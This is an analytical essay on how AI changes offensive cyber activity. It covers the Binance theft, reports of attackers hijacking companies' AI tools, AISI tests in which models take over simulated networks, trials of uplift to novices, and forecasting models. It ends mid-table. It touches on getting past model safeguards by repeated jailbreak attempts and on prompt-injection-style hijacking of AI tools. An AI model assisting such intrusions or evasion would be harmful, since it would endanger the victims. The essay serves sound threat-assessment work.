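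The operations that reached the largest real audiences had state broadcasters to distribute their material. AI made the articles cheap to produce but didn't supply an audience. In Teece's terms, distribution was a complementary asset, which the broadcasters owned and LKM lacked.

### What was new in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. Futurism's report that month on Binance's own investigation described long preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

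In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the attackers' use of Binance's own AI tool was the only new part of the theft and that they could have taken every other step without AI.

The theft still counts as an offensive use of AI because the attackers used an AI system to carry it out, regardless of who owned the system. But it is weak evidence about whether AI made them more capable. Their success seems to have depended on deception and patience, and with months to prepare and a possible reward of billions, a great deal of work by hand would have been worthwhile.

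Even the hijacked tool had some precedent. The group that tricked an AI vendor's testing system had already used a victim's own AI against the victim by August. Both groups discovered a weakness in how companies use AI, and they may not have needed a capable model of their own to exploit it. Attackers may therefore find more uses of this kind as companies give AI tools access to valuable systems, even if the models available to attackers stop improving.

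### Why these cases may mislead

Collier and Clayton were sceptical of claims about novelty well before these reports appeared. Organisations that have had a break-in often say they were victims of a "sophisticated attack", which suggests that reasonable precautions couldn't have prevented it. Blaming AI may be an even better excuse. Security companies also benefit when attackers seem formidable, because they sell protection.

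AI companies have mixed incentives when they report misuse. A frightening account of what criminals did with a model also advertises the model's abilities. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. According to the report, attackers used none of Anthropic's most advanced and heavily protected models in the hacking cases, which is good publicity for those models' safeguards. But the company also had to admit that its safeguards had failed to stop serious crimes, and a company that cared only about its image might have said less.

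Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They can therefore show that something has happened, but not how often. The 832 banned accounts are a broader sample, but they cover only people Anthropic caught.

Each company also sees only part of what attackers do. Google doesn't think the criminals with the AI-developed zero-day used its model, Gemini, and the dating-app studio gave different tasks to models from different companies. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines may never appear in an AI company's logs. Google's chief analyst John Hultquist told ITPro that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", which is a reasonable working assumption but not based on a count.

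Platform logs still avoid some of the problems with forum evidence. They record what a person asked the model to do, whereas a forum member can exaggerate a success or keep quiet about it. Logs can also reveal an operation before it reaches any victim. Anthropic found several influence campaigns this way before they had built an audience.

Logs also record failed attempts, which histories of attack methods mostly leave out. Anthropic could see that the group looking for an unreleased model had tried more than a dozen routes without success. A company with thousands of such records could calculate how often different kinds of attacker try something new and how often it works, but so far AI companies have mostly published accounts of individual cases.

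Outside evidence makes some of the accounts more convincing. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic did, Microsoft independently described the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. For its hacking cases, Anthropic also published technical details, such as server addresses, that other investigators can compare with their own records. Investigators can't use these details to check Anthropic's estimates of uplift, because the details don't show what an attacker could have done without Claude.

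## What controlled tests show about the skill an attacker still needs

Controlled tests give better evidence of uplift than an AI company's logs, because researchers choose the target and decide who gets AI. In some tests, a model attacks a practice network by itself. In others, researchers compare people with AI to people without it, which measures uplift most directly.

### Models that attack networks alone

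The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

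AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows much of the usual security advice. AISI did not deliberately add a way to break in. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the company's systems. To succeed, they had to recover a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give them control of the research computers.

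Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. The models formed and tested theories about how the protected services worked and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

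Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection against malicious software, but nobody responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

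GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so these conditions probably don't explain why the newer models did so much better. But the conditions make it hard to say how the newer models would do against a company with a security team. Zero Energy was harder than many real networks in one respect, because it had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, and attackers often get in through one or the other.

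Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for hacking ability, found a limit in GPT-6 Astra that AISI's testing did not. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results may differ because the testers defined "hardened" differently, or because the router gave the models a head start in Zero Energy.

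### Whether AI helps novices more than experts

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with varying hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. The report's wider analysis suggested that AI could help both skilled and unskilled attackers in some phases of an attack, especially in deceiving people.

Larger studies followed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) examines reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a program does without its source code. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis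 and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of a 24-hour university hacking contest. A bigger contest, NeuroGrid, attracted teams with and without AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

| Study | People | Task | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, half of them with AI | Three simulated attacks with several stages each | With AI, 18 percentage points more finished the easiest attack | 5 points more |
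| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices and 24 experts | Explaining how two programs could be made to reveal a secret | With AI, understood about 98% more per minute | No significant change |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 contestants, all offered AI | 17 hacking puzzles | 64% of those who knew AI well got medium or high scores | Those who also knew AI well got the highest scores |
| NeuroGrid | 120 teams with AI, 958 without | 36 hacking puzzles | Largest advantage in puzzles solved | Smaller advantage in puzzles solved |

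RAND's trial has the best design, but its results are uncertain. Most of the differences between people with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. For example, suppose a trial has 40 novices in each group, and 20% finish an attack without AI while 38% finish it with AI. That 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so AI may not have helped at all.

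AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it kept them going by giving them basic skills, motivation or both. Safeguards led a model to refuse a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of that half needed at least three follow-ups.

The reverse-engineering study found a clearer effect. Each participant analysed one program with AI and another without, and the researchers graded their written explanations. With AI, novices understood the programs about as quickly as experts did. Experts gained little, and the models' mistakes sometimes misled them about where a flaw was. Today's experts might gain more, because the participants used models such as GPT-4o, which were far weaker than those of late 2026.

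Reports on NeuroGrid appear to disagree about which teams AI helped. Help Net Security emphasised the benefit to lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for the less skilled. Figures in MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* suggest that the two reports used different measures. Teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of teams without it, but only a 70% higher rate when compared with the top human teams. Elite teams gained most in output over a fixed time, producing up to 4.1 times as much, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. AI therefore seems to have helped weak teams solve at least some challenges and strong teams work faster. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that chose it may also have differed in skill.

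Whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts can depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. If AI raises a novice from one solved puzzle to three and an expert from ten to 15, the expert goes from solving ten times as many puzzles as the novice to five times as many, but the expert's lead grows from nine puzzles to 12. Together, the studies give moderate evidence that chatbots narrowed the gap on fairly simple tasks, but no evidence that chatbots made novices able to carry out a difficult attack.

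### When the person becomes the bottleneck

The university contest helps explain why chatbots did so little for many people. Contestants often pasted in a whole puzzle and asked the model to solve it. When that failed, some of the weakest asked again, and succeeded only 13% of the time. Experienced players gave the model information it couldn't get on its own. One successful team, for example, pointed out that the delays in a server's replies seemed deliberate.

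Tang and colleagues also gave the puzzles to AI agents that worked without a person. The best agent would have come second in the contest, after about four hours of computing that cost $95. It used a model that was also available to the contestants. The model evidently contained enough knowledge to solve many of the puzzles, but most contestants couldn't get that knowledge out of it.

RAND found an even larger difference when it repeated its own tests with agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the attacks from the trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent completed each attack in under an hour, while people with chatbots in the trial had eight hours and almost never finished the harder ones. Running all the attacks with the agent cost less than $20 in total. The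 prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

Skill had nearly stopped mattering on these tasks, since a novice and an expert could both start the agent and wait. But RAND didn't observe any novices doing this, and some might struggle to install the agent or notice that it was stuck. The models were also newer than those in the trial, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing chatbots with agents.

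### What is scarce when skill is cheap

A ransomware negotiator who can't program could use an AI agent to build a tool for sorting stolen files without a partner. By making such skills easier to obtain, agents should shift invention towards people who keep the profits from what they invent.

It should also shorten the delay before first use. Suppose 1,000 criminals would profit from a new method but only ten could build it, and each of those ten has a 2% chance of trying it in any month. On average, it would take about five and a half months for someone to try it. If agents enable 500 of the criminals to build it, someone will almost certainly try it in the first month. The rival view is then nearly right, because it hardly matters how criminals organise themselves. The hypothesis still matters for methods that need several people to cooperate, or that offer too little reward to the people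 who could try them.

Access to a capable model then becomes more important. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and its successor succeeded every time, so a difference of one model generation can determine whether an attack on a well-protected network succeeds. Most attackers can't get versions of the newest models that lack safeguards. OpenAI says that in its jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

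An attacker who needs a single answer could still keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts give a 59% chance that at least one works. But a 15-hour intrusion requires the model to comply with requests repeatedly, while OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. Safeguards are therefore probably better at stopping long autonomous attacks than at keeping people from getting isolated advice.

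The other limit is the ability to collect money. Access to a network sold for $439 on average in 2026. If an attacker could get GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, that access plus a median run of the model would cost about $600, far less than a typical ransom. An attacker who can't persuade a victim to pay, or can't launder the proceeds, gains little from making the break-in even cheaper.

### Schneier's argument about skill and norms

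In a July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated what people can do from what they have learned to do, and he thinks this is dangerous. Hackers in the 1990s needed to understand the systems they attacked. "Script kiddies" then used tools that others had written, and AI now lets people attack with even less knowledge.

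Schneier says any doctor could explain how to poison someone without a trace, and any bridge engineer could explain how to blow up a bridge. He believes they rarely do such things because their long training also teaches them a moral code. AI gives the same ability to people who never learned a profession's norms. He expects safeguards and monitoring to fail because people will run open models on their own computers. He also doesn't think developers can remove the dangerous knowledge, since defenders need it to find and fix flaws.

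A reader of the essay suggested instead that long training filters people, because teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous and impulsive people seldom finish. If so, professionals may be no more moral than when they began training. Schneier's conclusion holds either way, because a person with an AI agent avoids both the moral education and the filter.

AISI's results count against another reader's argument that a huge increase in unskilled attackers wouldn't matter, because a defence that stops one would stop them all. Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, although the network was the same each time. If five attackers each had an independent 30% chance of getting into a real company, at least one would succeed 83% of the time.

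The argument about norms is weaker for profit-driven crime. The three BlackCat affiliates worked in cybersecurity and attacked companies anyway, and most ransomware criminals never belonged to a profession that might have restrained them. Schneier's argument applies better to people who want to do damage. They don't need a victim to pay or a launderer to help, so they may lack only the ability to break in.

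He probably exaggerates in saying that small open models, especially several working together, are as good as the leading ones. The later Zero Energy results show large differences even between one company's successive models. But RAND's attacks did not require the newest model, and many real networks are easier to attack than Zero Energy. An open model too weak for a hardened network could still let a great many people attack neglected ones.

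### What the tests leave out

None of these tests involved finding a victim who would pay or collecting the money. AISI chose the target and told the model what to obtain. A real extortionist has to judge whether a company can afford the ransom, which of its files would embarrass it and whether attacking it will attract too much police attention.

The tests also provide little evidence about staying hidden. In The Last Ones, models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Irregular did test evasion, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks. Evasion may improve more slowly because an attacker often can't tell when a defender has noticed something, whereas a failed exploit is usually obvious.

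Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking in, a 50% chance of remaining unnoticed for long enough and a 28% chance that the victim pays. The operation then succeeds 2.8% of the time. If AI makes the break-in certain, success rises fivefold to 14%, so the tests matter even though they cover only one part of an attack. But the other 86% of operations still end without a payment, and further progress in hacking wouldn't change that.

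Sceptics have also pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 caused no cyber catastrophe, even though the model performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, as Epoch AI notes in its review of the evidence. This suggests that capability alone doesn't quickly produce disaster, but it doesn't show whether the reason was safeguards, a lack of people with an incentive to attack, or difficulty in the stages of an attack that nobody tested.

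AI may help with those stages as well. Investigators have found that attackers already use it to read stolen files and write to victims, but no published trial measures whether this brings in more money. Such a trial would be hard to run, because volunteers can't extort real companies. Tests with active defenders are more practical. RAND recommends them, but warns that they cost much more and depend on how good the defenders are.

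### Testers as explorers

The people who run these tests explore offensive uses of AI for public, commercial or academic reasons, and they may get a model before criminals can. For example, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released it. Testers will therefore often be the first to know when a new model makes a new kind of break-in possible.

But testers prefer tasks they can score. They can easily check whether a model recovered a password, but not how frightening its ransom letter is. They are therefore likely to explore break-ins thoroughly and leave it to people who profit from attacks to find better ways of choosing, deceiving and pressuring victims. The hypothesis should hold best for those uses of AI.

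A published success can also persuade attackers to experiment. Suppose an AI method would earn an attacker $30,000 if it worked, and testing it would cost $5,000. An attacker who thinks it has a 10% chance of working expects to earn $3,000 and won't try it. If a published test raises that estimate to 60%, the expected earnings rise to $18,000 and the experiment is worthwhile. The published result can have this effect even if it includes no technical details.

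Defenders get the same news as attackers, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their defences. But defenders usually have more work to do before they benefit, and an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't finished that work. A UK government pilot in June 2026 used AI models to look for flaws in departments' public code, and concluded that "Finding isn’t the same as fixing", because staff still had to decide which flaws mattered, write corrections and check them.

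Testers can shift the advantage back to defenders by giving them the details first, or by testing the defenders' own systems. AISI used AI models to attack its own cloud systems, found insecure settings and improved the systems' security before publishing what it had learned. The most useful results came from the methods that took the most work from its staff, who either built a custom test or guided the model. At least on the defending side, skilled people could still get more out of a model than it achieved alone.

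## How to put incentives and skill into a forecast

AISI's tests show that a model can take over a well-protected simulated network. Forecasting when criminals will do this to real companies also requires estimating how many people have a reason to try, how many of them have the skill, and how often they succeed. Some published forecasts address these questions, while others assume that attackers will use whatever capabilities AI has.

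### What forecasters assume about attackers

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It divided attackers into highly capable states, a middle group that includes organised criminals, and novices such as hacktivists and opportunistic thieves. The NCSC rated each group's intent and capability, then estimated how much AI would help that group at each stage of an attack. It expected organised criminals, for example, to get "minimal uplift" in writing malware but more help with writing deceptive messages and extracting data.

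This approach keeps intent separate from skill, but it rates the intent of everyone in the middle group as "high". A gang whose programmer earns a fixed wage gets the same rating as one whose members share every ransom, although the second gang's programmer has much more reason to experiment.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) also predicted that skilled criminals would find ways around the safeguards on AI models and commercial testing tools, then sell the results as a service to people who lack their skill. The agency didn't discuss whether these sellers could overcome the copying and distrust that make new tools hard to sell to criminals. Its latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the projections to 2028.

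Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each kind they multiply four estimates:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 groups each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of harm with each success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the harm would be about five times as large. The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to get through every necessary step. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 8% of the time. If each step works 80% of the time, it succeeds 33% of the time.

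Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the numbers for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, would change as AI solved harder problems in two sets of hacking tests. For the other scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts. Murray and colleagues then extrapolated to an AI that could reliably solve every problem, and the estimated risk rose considerably. The best systems at the time solved 55% of one set and 12.5% of the other.

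Murray and colleagues assume in their model that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that every attacker in a scenario uses them fully. That is a sensible way to measure what AI could add, but it leaves out the delay before anyone uses it. They also favoured kinds of attack that were already common, so the model doesn't cover new uses of AI that don't resemble familiar attacks.

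A forecast could still account for incentives through the number of attackers and attempts. The experts disagreed most about these quantities, and more so as the test problems got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the number of attackers, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

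In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) starts from capability, with five levels of AI that range from today's systems to ones that break what now look like hard limits. He separately considers whether developers can control who gets them, and he distinguishes six kinds of attacker by motive, including thrill seekers and insiders. He arrives at a list of 44 expected effects, some helping attackers and others helping defenders, rather than a date or a rate of attacks.

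A warning can reasonably rest on more assumptions than a forecast. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risks. Defenders need time to prepare, so it makes sense to warn them before anyone knows when criminals will use that progress.

### How earlier predictions turned out

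Enough time has passed to compare some of NCSC's predictions with events.

| Prediction | Made in | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve existing methods rather than create new ones | 2024 and 2025 | Largely right |
| AI will help attackers analyse stolen data | 2024 | Right that attackers would do this, but nobody has measured what they gained |
| AI won't help novices move through a network they have entered | 2024, for two years | Probably right at first, but some suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had done this by August 2026 |
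| In the near term, only highly capable states will get the most from AI in advanced operations | 2025 | Probably too narrow, given the hacktivist and the Changsha team |
| Skilled criminals will sell AI tools to less skilled ones | 2024 and 2025 | Partly right, but many products were poor and free testing frameworks mattered more |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | 2025, to 2027 | Still open: models have done this in tests, but people directed most known campaigns |

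The NCSC was better at predicting which methods attackers would use than who would use them or where they would get their tools. Incentives and skill matter most for the last two questions. The 2024 assessment also assumed no major breakthrough in AI, so its estimates for novices were bound to become outdated quickly if models improved faster than expected.

NCSC calls fully automated attacks unlikely, which in UK intelligence assessments means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. If such an attack happened in 2027, NCSC wouldn't necessarily have been wrong, because about three in ten events that it calls unlikely should happen.

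Extrapolating from capability can mislead, as autumn 2026 showed. In early November, officials pointed to a surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

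Three weeks later, NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined security testers' frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The rise did come, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. They were using AI to search more cheaply for old mistakes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs.

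The NCSC now expects AI-powered malware to hit UK infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. It may be hard to tell whether this comes true, because "AI-powered" could describe a program that queries a model while it runs or an ordinary program that a criminal wrote with a coding assistant. The second kind will soon be so common that, if it counts, the prediction is nearly certain to come true.

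### Six stages in the growth of a cybercrime

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to judge which new crimes might grow. It compares cybercriminals to technology start-up founders and describes six factors that determine whether a criminal business gets started and how large it becomes. The table applies this framework to the automated extortion of small businesses that *Ransomware 3.0* predicts.

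| Stage | Question | Automated extortion of small businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist first? | Capable models, stolen passwords and cryptocurrency, which all exist |
| Barriers to entry | What do newcomers lack? | Technical skill, though free frameworks now supply much of it |
| Paths to scale | How could a small success grow? | The inventor could run more agents or rent the system to others |
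| Bottlenecks | What slows growth? | Negotiating with many victims and laundering many small payments |
| Weak defenders | Why does nobody stop it? | Small firms have few security staff, and police can't pursue every small case |
| Saturation | What finally limits growth? | Victims stop paying, or too many gangs attack the same firms |

Tests of hacking ability mostly concern the second stage, so a forecaster should ask whether AI helps at the later ones too.

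Criminals also have trouble paying for experiments. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, Anderson and his co-authors explain that a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it must fund new products from its profits. They compare this to running a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A lone criminal who has the incentive and the skill may still lack the money. One reader replied that most lawful businesses used to start on such a budget, and that some states probably finance criminals. Cheap AI agents also weaken the constraint, since many experiments now cost less than a month's rent on a server.

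Hughes and colleagues, who apply the six stages to AI, say that many experiments with new criminal methods fail before they can grow, and that those that succeed often take a long time to mature. They consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals will do, partly because an old method that already fits the business may cost less than a new one.

The six stages help identify which uses of AI could become large businesses, but not how soon someone will try one.

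### A simple model of the wait for first use

The following model is illustrative. Its numbers are invented, and it is useful mainly for showing which of them matter. The clock starts when AI becomes good enough for a particular use. If each group i contains Nᵢ attackers with both the incentive and the skill, and each has a yearly chance pᵢ of making the method work on a real victim, the yearly rate of first use is:

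λ = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …

The median wait, the time by which first use is as likely as not to have happened, is:

median wait = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ

Suppose there are 10,000 criminals, of whom 1% have the skill to find a new attack use and 5% have a sufficient incentive. If the two traits are independent, 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 criminals have both. Suppose 20 state teams also have both, and each of these 25 actors has a 2% chance per year of finding a new use. The rate is then 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 discoveries per year, and the median wait for the first is about 1.4 years.

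Now suppose AI increases the number of criminals with enough skill tenfold. If the traits are still independent, 50 criminals have both. The rate rises to 70 × 0.02 = 1.4, and the median wait falls to six months. The chance of first use within a year, 1 − e^(−λ), rises from 39% to 75%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the work by Murray and colleagues, ends by estimating a similar quantity, the yearly probability of at least one successful incident. The main difference is that the waiting-time model counts only attackers who have a reason to use the method.

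### Why it matters whether incentives and skill go together

There is little reason to believe that skill and incentive are independent, though the assumption is convenient. With the same 100 skilled criminals and 500 with an incentive, anywhere from none to 100 could have both.

| Criminals with both | Yearly rate | Median wait | Chance that a criminal is first | Median wait without state teams |
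|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 years | 0% | No first use |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 20% | 6.9 years |
| 50 | 1.4 | 6 months | 71% | 8 months |
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.5 months | 83% | 4 months |

The last column is most relevant to uses such as automated extortion, which few states other than North Korea have much reason to invent. Without the state teams, raising the overlap from five criminals to 50 cuts the median wait from nearly seven years to eight months. The overlap among criminals matters much less for espionage methods, because the state teams are likely to find those anyway.

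Fewer people have both the skill and the incentive than independence implies. Hughes and colleagues point out that lawful technology companies compete for skilled people and often draw them away from crime. The division of profits within a gang can have a similar effect, since the programmer may have the skill while the affiliate has the incentive. In that case, paying programmers a share of each ransom would give them both, which could shorten the wait for a new attack use as much as a better model would.

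Other things make it larger. A criminal who expects to earn a lot from a new method has a reason to learn the necessary skill or hire someone who has it. Lawful work may also become harder to find as an alternative to crime. In 2026, forum members complained that freelance programming jobs were becoming scarce.

The 2% chance of success is just as uncertain as the overlap. The median wait in the first example would be 14 years at 0.2% and about seven weeks at 20%. Attackers also don't act independently. A new model or a published test can prompt many of them to try the same thing in the same month, so first uses are likely to come in bursts after such events.

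### Adding the spread to other attackers

A method that one group uses in secret does much less damage than one that thousands copy, so a forecast should treat invention and spread as separate steps. Suppose a state team's method has a 5% chance of spreading widely, because states keep their methods secret, and a criminal's method has a 30% chance. If attackers keep inventing the method independently until a version spreads, each group's contribution to the rate of spread is its rate of invention multiplied by its method's chance of spreading.

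With five criminals who have both incentive and skill, the rate of inventions that spread is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05 a year, which gives a median wait of 14 years. With 50 such criminals, the rate is 0.32 and the median wait is about two years. In this example, AI brings the first use nearly three times as soon and the first invention that spreads more than six times as soon. The second effect is larger because AI has shifted invention from states, which keep their inventions secret, to criminals, who often sell or leak them.

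The time the method takes to spread comes on top of this. In the past, that has ranged from hours, for the Log4j flaw, to about a year, for leak sites. Free frameworks and coding agents should move more methods towards the shorter end of that range.

### Saxe's case that exploits don't cause attacks

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues that attackers want money, secrets or disruption and choose the easiest way to get them. Most can already reach their goals with simple phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws, so a supply of new flaws doesn't remove an obstacle for them. Saxe therefore thinks that many commentators misunderstood attackers when they predicted, after the announcement of Claude Mythos, that AI's ability to find software flaws would produce a huge increase in attacks.

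Saxe supports this with three earlier predictions that cheap chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes would lead to enormous waves of deceptive messages, phone fraud and misinformation. All three technologies became cheap and easy to use, but attackers adopted them gradually. He thinks new exploits should spread even more slowly, because using one against a real target takes more skill than writing phishing messages with AI.

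A reader objected that the fraud wave had arrived, since losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average of about 38% a year. The same reader described the growth as fairly steady since 2020, so it began well before ChatGPT. Fraud has become a much bigger problem, but these figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI.

In the waiting-time model, Saxe's argument reduces the number of criminals with an incentive. If only 0.5% of criminals, rather than 5%, would gain from exploiting newly discovered flaws, the median wait for the first criminal use rises from about seven years to 69, assuming independent traits and no state teams. The numbers are invented and the result is extreme, but it illustrates that a capability may matter little to people who don't need it.

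The attacks that NCSC reported in November 2026 give Saxe some support, because they exploited familiar weaknesses. But they also show a limit to his argument, because AI can increase attacks by making the easiest method less work, even if it gives attackers no new ability. An attacker who used to check 20 companies for a forgotten key may now check 2,000. Saxe accepts that attackers will keep using AI more, and wants forecasters to ask which attackers a new model would help, what they would do with it and what might slow them down.

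His argument also works better for forecasting the number of attacks than the date of the first one. If 99.9% of 10,000 criminals have no use for a method, most attacks won't involve it, but the other ten criminals could still find a use for it next month.

### Maschmeyer's case that automation favours defenders

Saxe doubts that most attackers need better AI, and Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, doubts that it makes the best attackers more successful. Maschmeyer's essay for the website Lawfare summarises his article in the journal *International Security*. He distinguishes efficiency, which means doing more work faster, from effectiveness, which means reliably getting into a system, achieving the intended result and avoiding detection.

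In his view, language models help defenders more than attackers, because they are good at recognising patterns, which suits detection, but struggle to produce the original and deceptive work that attackers mainly need. He calls this difference the "Automation Gap" and expects it to widen as the stakes rise. An advanced state group may do worse with AI, because the model makes mistakes and uses familiar tools that defenders can spot.

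Maschmeyer tests this against three cases. In June 2025, Xbow, a start-up's AI system, topped a public ranking of people who report software flaws. It had reported almost 1,000 flaws, but a researcher who examined its profile found many of them fairly basic. The suspected Chinese group that used Claude against about 30 organisations got into only a few. Hacktivists who used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government had to guide the models through more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, another group had taken more than 15 times as much data without AI.

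These are reasonable objections to claims that AI has transformed hacking, but a high failure rate matters much more to some attackers than to others. Suppose AI cuts an attacker's chance of success per target from 10% to 5%, but allows 200 attempts instead of 20. A ransomware gang that will take any victim goes from two successes to ten, while a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry is half as likely to succeed. Maschmeyer accepts this point about crime and expects AI to give criminals a major boost against poorly defended organisations.

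His argument about advanced attackers is weaker than it was in April 2026. The AI models that solved Zero Energy that November built their own tools, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they mostly reproduce familiar patterns. But nobody was responding to alarms on that network, and AI has made less progress at avoiding detection. The NCSC says the frameworks behind the recent attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warns that later ones may be quieter.

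Maschmeyer says his predictions depend on both sides adopting AI, on defenders fixing flaws quickly and on no fundamental change in how AI works. The first two look doubtful in the short term. David Chismon, a senior technologist at NCSC, recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences can't yet be relied on. Even if Maschmeyer is right about the long run, attackers could benefit in the years before defenders catch up.

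### What a large pool of attackers changes

The waiting-time model gives no chance of success to anyone who lacks either the incentive or the skill. Supporters of the rival view would object that some people will try a method out of curiosity, get lucky or have a friend who can fill in what they don't know.

Suppose each of the other 9,995 criminals in the first example has one chance in 10,000 per year of making the method work. Together they add 1.0 to the yearly rate, twice as much as the five well-placed criminals and 20 state teams combined. The median wait falls from 1.4 years to five and a half months, and the first user has a two-in-three chance of being one of these 9,995. Neither Saxe's argument nor Maschmeyer's rules this out, since both are mainly about what typical or advanced attackers do.

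But if the chance is one in a million, the same 9,995 people add only 0.01 to the rate and hardly change the wait. Much of the disagreement between the hypothesis and the rival view therefore depends on this very small chance, which nobody has measured. AI agents probably increase it, since RAND's agent completed attacks from prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge.

It should increase less for methods that need several people to change how they work, so the rival view is most convincing for uses that one person can try in an afternoon. For these, a forecaster should assume that the first use will come within months of the capability, and concentrate on how far that use will spread.

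### Signs that should change a forecast

Since the model's numbers are so uncertain, a forecaster should decide in advance which observations would change them.

| Sign | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
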